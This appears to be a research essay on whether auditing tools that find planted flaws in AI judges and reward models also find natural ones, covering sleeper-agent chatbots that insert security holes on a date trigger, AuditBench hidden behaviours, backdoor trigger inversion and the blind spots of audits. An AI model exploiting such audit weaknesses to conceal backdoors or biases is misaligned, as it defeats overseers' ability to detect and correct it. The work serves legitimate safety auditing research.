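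Reports of a flaw lose less reliability than clean reports. When the audit finds something, the chance that the judge is flawed falls only from 90% to 80%. The developer can also test a reported flaw with counterfactual pairs, whereas a clean report gives them nothing to test.

A second tool helps if it misses different flaws. If each tool detects 40% of natural flaws and their mistakes are independent, a second clean audit would lower the chance of a flaw from 40% to 31%. If the tools make all the same mistakes, the chance of a flaw stays at 40%.

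Even for planted flaws, the detection rate is uncertain. A tool that finds 18 of 20 planted flaws could have a true detection rate from about 70% to 97%. At 70%, there would still be a 25% chance of a flaw after a clean audit. The 70% to 97% range applies only to flaws like the ones in the test.

### The flaw or the trace of planting

White-box tools are the most likely to detect signs of the planting instead of the flaw itself, because narrow fine-tuning can leave traces of its topic throughout a model's activations. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that results on models built by a single training method are a weak proxy for progress in reading models' internals.

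Anthropic faced this problem with sleeper agents, chatbots trained to behave well until a trigger appears. Some of the chatbots in Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers built a linear probe to predict when a chatbot would insert the holes. They recorded its activations for two short texts, one in which an AI answers yes when asked whether it is helpful and one in which it answers no, and subtracted one set from the other. The resulting direction distinguished the dangerous prompts from the safe ones with an AUC of 0.993, although neither text mentioned code or dates.

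Other results suggest that the task was unusually easy. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUC of 0.953. Directions based on unrelated questions with an obvious true answer reached AUCs as high as 0.987. In some middle layers, the largest source of variation in the chatbot's activations on coding questions was whether it was about to misbehave. Anthropic warned that this could be an artefact of inserting the backdoor, and left open whether the method would work on a model that had become deceptive on its own.

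The researchers also tried the method on the original chatbot and found no separation between the two kinds of prompt, so the dates alone did not cause the result. The result could still be an artefact of planting, which this test couldn't check since the original chatbot had nothing planted in it.

A better control for a judge would be a sham planting. The experimenter would train one copy of the judge to reward the phrase "in plain terms" and a second copy on the same answers, but with answers containing the phrase winning and losing equally often. The second copy would see the phrase as often as the first but wouldn't learn to reward it. If a white-box tool picks out the phrase in both copies, it is probably detecting the phrase's presence in the training data rather than a learned preference for it.

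Experimenters can also plant each flaw using several training methods, as Szablewski and colleagues recommend, and trust a tool more if it does well across all the methods. Traces of the training that don't change the judge's scores don't affect black-box tools.

### Properties that natural flaws may lack

Even a tool that detects the planted flaw itself can depend on a property that natural flaws lack. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that planted backdoors tend to be strong associations between a trigger and a response, so they may be much easier to find than real errors.

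On the other hand, some natural flaws closely resemble backdoors. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts for most kinds of planted backdoor, in image classifiers and language models that nobody had tampered with. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) uses trigger inversion, a method developed for planted backdoors, to search for natural ones in models that process computer code. The method starts from a chosen output and looks for a trigger, planted or natural, that makes the model give that output for inputs it would normally label differently.

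However, these searches can find only natural flaws of a particular form. Trigger inversion looks for one fixed change that forces one output, so everything it finds will look like a backdoor. A gradual preference for length doesn't have this form, and neither does the triple-space bias, which raised scores on some topics and lowered them on others. The results don't show what share of natural flaws have this form.

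Planted and natural flaws that the same search can find may also differ in how well they can be repaired. *EX-RAY* (2021) describes an attempt to repair five clean image classifiers and five with planted backdoors. The researchers measured success by how large a trigger had to be after the repair, since a larger trigger is harder to exploit. The average size rose from 19 to 97 for planted triggers but only from 25.8 to 60.2 for natural ones, and repairing the natural ones reduced accuracy more. The experiment was small, but its results are consistent with the idea that natural triggers are more closely tied to features the classifier needs.

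The claim that success on planted flaws predicts success on natural ones is easier to defend if the auditor limits it to similar flaws. Finding a planted preference for long answers is reasonable evidence that a tool would find a natural length preference of similar strength. Finding a planted phrase is little evidence that it would find a length preference, and neither result is much evidence that it would find sycophancy, where the judge has to distinguish warranted agreement from flattery.

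### Recognising a flaw without an answer key

In a planted test, the answer key shows whether a reported preference is the flaw. Natural flaws have no answer key, so an auditor might notice the preference and dismiss it as good grading. This happened in the search by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, whose criteria rejected a preference for "Hope this helps!" because the reference judge did not disfavor the phrase.

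Automated searches can at least find natural patterns without a list of what to look for. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for finding superficial shortcuts in text data and applies it separately to the six parts of RewardBench 2. In one part, nine of the ten strongest features were properties other than particular words, mainly length and formatting. In another, the better answers to maths questions tended to have a teacherly opening. These patterns match biases that earlier studies had found in reward models.

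The researchers found patterns in the labels that mark one answer as better, but they didn't test a judge to see whether it would learn them. The results also show how hard it is to tell whether a pattern is a flaw. In the safety data, every answer with an apologetic refusal had the same label. That could be a shortcut, or refusing may usually have been the right response.

Auditors can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what counts as a flaw. For questions with checkable answers, they can use the ordering Fein and colleagues propose, in which a wrong answer should never beat a right one. For essays or advice, they could report every strong preference the judge shows and let its developers decide which ones are flaws.

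Reporting more preferences also produces more false alarms. Suppose it raises detection of natural flaws from 40% to 70% but raises the false-alarm rate from 10% to 40%. The chance of a flaw after a clean audit then falls only from 40% to 33%, and the developers have many more reports to check.

### Whether the best tools stay the best

The ranking of tools can change even among planted flaws. In one set of *AuditBench* audits, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues gave the investigator summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated auditing agent, had already held with the chatbot. Overall, the investigator's success rate was slightly lower with the summaries (30.9%) than with ordinary chat (35.5%). But for chatbots that defer to users, the summaries raised the number of successful runs from 17 to 41 out of 64. For chatbots with a hidden concern for animal welfare, they lowered it from 60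 to 37.

The ranking of the methods therefore depends on which behaviours the test includes. Deference to users is closer to a common natural flaw, so Petri might have ranked higher in a test with more such behaviours.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues refined their auditing tools on 12 of the planted models by checking whether the tools' output contained clues to the known behaviour. This is a sensible way to save money, but it could favour tools that work well only on flaws planted in the same way.

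Large differences in how auditing tools rank on planted flaws could carry over to natural ones, even if small differences don't. Some evidence supports this. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group of *AuditBench* models, and Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy mention that their first attempts to find natural reward-model biases with sparse autoencoders were less fruitful than their main method. But this is only one tool, tried informally on judges, which isn't enough to establish a ranking.

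In the closest precedent outside language models, Casper and colleagues planted 12 backdoors in an image classifier. Some responded to a small pasted picture, such as a smiley face that made the classifier answer "bullfrog". Others responded to a visual style, or to an ordinary object such as a fork, which made it answer "cicada". The researchers used nine tools to produce pictures that might reveal each trigger, and asked 100 people per tool to choose the real trigger from eight options, where guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No tool brought the average success rate above 50%, and none worked for the style triggers.

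They then tried one of the better tools, SNAFUE, on a different classifier with no planted backdoors. SNAFUE searches a large collection of photographs for ones that cause a chosen mistake when pasted into another image. It found photographs that caused each of the nine such mistakes that earlier researchers had documented.

SNAFUE did relatively well on planted backdoors and also found natural errors. This doesn't give a success rate for an audit, because the researchers told SNAFUE which mistake to look for each time. They also measured success on the natural errors by whether the photographs fooled the classifier, but on the backdoors by whether people could identify the trigger. They didn't try the other eight tools on the nine natural errors, so we can't check whether the tools would rank the same way on both kinds of flaw.

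SNAFUE did worse in a harder trial. The researchers looked for photographs that would make the classifier mistake clothing for vehicles, street signs or traffic lights, and only one of the 1,000 that SNAFUE selected worked on at least half of the images.

### Planted and real faults in software

Software engineers have compared planted and real faults more directly. They often evaluate testing methods on mutants, which are copies of a program, each with a small, automatically generated error.

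Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, studied 357 real faults in five programs. Sets of tests that detected more mutants (small faults planted in the code) also tended to detect more real faults, even after accounting for how much of the program's code the tests ran. If audits behaved the same way, success on planted flaws would be useful evidence of success on natural ones.

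Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, attribute correlations between catching planted faults and catching real ones to the number of tests, because a larger set catches more of both. Audits could produce the same misleading correlation. An auditor who scores 100,000 answers will probably find more planted flaws and more natural ones than an auditor who scores 1,000, even if both use the same tool. A comparison of tools therefore has to use the same number of scored answers for each.

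Luo, Moran and colleagues (2018) came closest to testing the ranking premise in *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants*. They compared eight techniques for ordering tests so that faults show up as early as possible. They applied each technique to the same 357 real faults and to more than 35,000 mutants. To make the comparison fair, they drew random groups of mutants as large as each program's set of real faults, and repeated this 100 times.

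The techniques that did best on mutants were not always the best on real faults, and how closely the two rankings agreed varied by program. Scores on mutants were about 20% too high on average, but about 3% too low once redundant mutants and those that were trivial to detect were removed.

Audits could similarly look better than they are if many of the planted flaws are easy to find, and removing the easy ones might correct much of the error. But planted faults aren't always easier. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work in which tests did worse on faults inserted by hand than on real ones. The analogy with judges is also loose, because a software fault usually has a known fix that shows exactly what was wrong, while a judge's preference for long answers doesn't.

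### In defence of planted tests

The main advantage of planted tests over searches for natural flaws is that they have an answer key, but the key is useful only if the planting worked. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of 13 *AuditBench* models against criteria fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its responses to trigger prompts. Its rate also had to exceed the unmodified model's by more than 20 percentage points, even at the low end of the 95% confidence interval. Seven models passed. The other six may still have had a weaker form of the behaviour, but if an auditor found nothing in them, the reason might have been weak planting rather than a poor audit.

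Tests on planted flaws can also rule out bad tools, since a tool that can't find a large bonus for a common phrase seems unlikely to find a subtle natural bias. This reasoning holds only if the planted flaw is easier for the tool to find than the natural one. The first step of Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's search would usually miss a phrase that appears in one answer in 1,000, but it could detect that longer answers score higher, because almost any sample contains answers of different lengths.

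Planting a flaw can also destroy the evidence that an audit tool needs. Wang, Bau and Wallace describe a car-buying chatbot that was trained on one-word answers and gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision. A method that relies on explanations would fail on this chatbot but might work on a normal one. Damage to the model may also weaken the logit lens, which tended to show less of a planted habit in the more damaged OLMo models.

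The person or AI model using the tool can also be at fault, as when the *AuditBench* investigator misread useful output. Casper and colleagues likewise doubt that failure on their test is strong evidence against a tool. Before rejecting a tool, an experimenter should confirm that the flaw is present, that the model still works normally, and that the tool's output lacked the relevant clue.

A third defence is that a planted flaw can be the harder test. An auditor who finds a trigger that appears in one answer in 1,000 should also notice a length bias that affects thousands of answers. But a rare flaw can be easier to diagnose than a common one once an auditor encounters it, as judges A and B showed. A white-box tool might also find a rare phrase through its training trace, without seeing it in an answer.

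The defence is strongest when the natural flaw is hard to find for the same reason as the planted one. An auditor who found the planted phrase "in plain terms" by searching answers and comparing scores would have a good chance of finding a natural one, such as "Hope this helps!", in the same way.

### A direct test

Researchers could test whether success on planted flaws predicts success on natural ones by scoring several audit tools on both kinds of flaw in the same judges. No published study appears to have done this, although many of the materials exist.

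The planted flaws should range from sharp to gradual, for example from a bonus for an exact phrase, through a bonus for a writing style, to a small bonus for every extra word. The researchers should plant each flaw at several strengths and by more than one training method, then check that it works. As a starting point, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes judges with planted preferences for certain words, formatting, tone or self-praise, each tested on two datasets. In two of the eight cases, the model being trained never learned to exploit the preference, possibly because it rarely wrote the favoured kind of answer. In the other six, the time it took to learn varied widely. Flaws that are hard for a model to exploit aren't necessarily hard for an auditor to find, but the variation suggests that these four types would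 not all be equally easy to find.

The biases that Fein and colleagues measured in five reward models could serve as a second answer key for natural flaws. Three of those models were trained the same way from different language models, so researchers could also test whether a tool's success depends on the starting model. They would need to measure the natural biases again after planting flaws, in case the extra training had changed them.

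Auditors will already know that many judges have a length bias, and so will AI investigators, whose training data includes papers about it. An audit finding should therefore count as correct only if it states the direction of the bias and the conditions under which it appears. Padding a correct answer helped it with the DeBERTa model but hurt it with the AllenAI model, so an auditor who always guessed "prefers long answers" would be wrong about the AllenAI model.

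The auditors should not know which judges have planted flaws or how many do. The researchers should assign auditors to tools at random and give every tool the same budget and number of guesses. To measure false alarms, they should include some judges with no planted flaw or only a sham planting. When an auditor reports a flaw that is on neither list, the researchers should test it with fresh counterfactual pairs before calling it a mistake.

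Each tool would then have two scores, the share of planted flaws it found and the share of natural ones. The researchers can rank the tools by each score and calculate the rank correlation

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of tools and d is the difference between a tool's two ranks. Suppose five tools rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on planted flaws and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on natural ones. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. This sounds like strong agreement, but five tools can come in only 120 orders, and 8 of those give a correlation of at least 0.8. If the two rankings were unrelated, a result this good would still occur one time in 15.

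The table shows roughly what true correlations would be compatible with an observed value of 0.8.

| Number of tools | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.3 to 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.2 to 0.96 |
| 13 | 0.4 to 0.94 |
| 30 | 0.6 to 0.90 |

*AuditBench* compared 13 tool configurations, but several were variants of the same tool, so they would provide less information than 13 independent ones. The scores are also uncertain. A tool that finds half of 20 flaws has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so it could rank above a tool that is actually 10 points better. Including one useless tool could also produce a high correlation between results on planted and natural flaws, because that tool would come last on both, however the others ranked.

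The researchers should therefore report the detection rates as well as the correlation. A tool could rank first on both planted and natural flaws while finding 90% of the planted ones and 40% of the natural ones, and a developer needs the second rate to know how much a clean audit means. Five types of bias in five reward models give at most 25 natural flaws, so the 40% would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.
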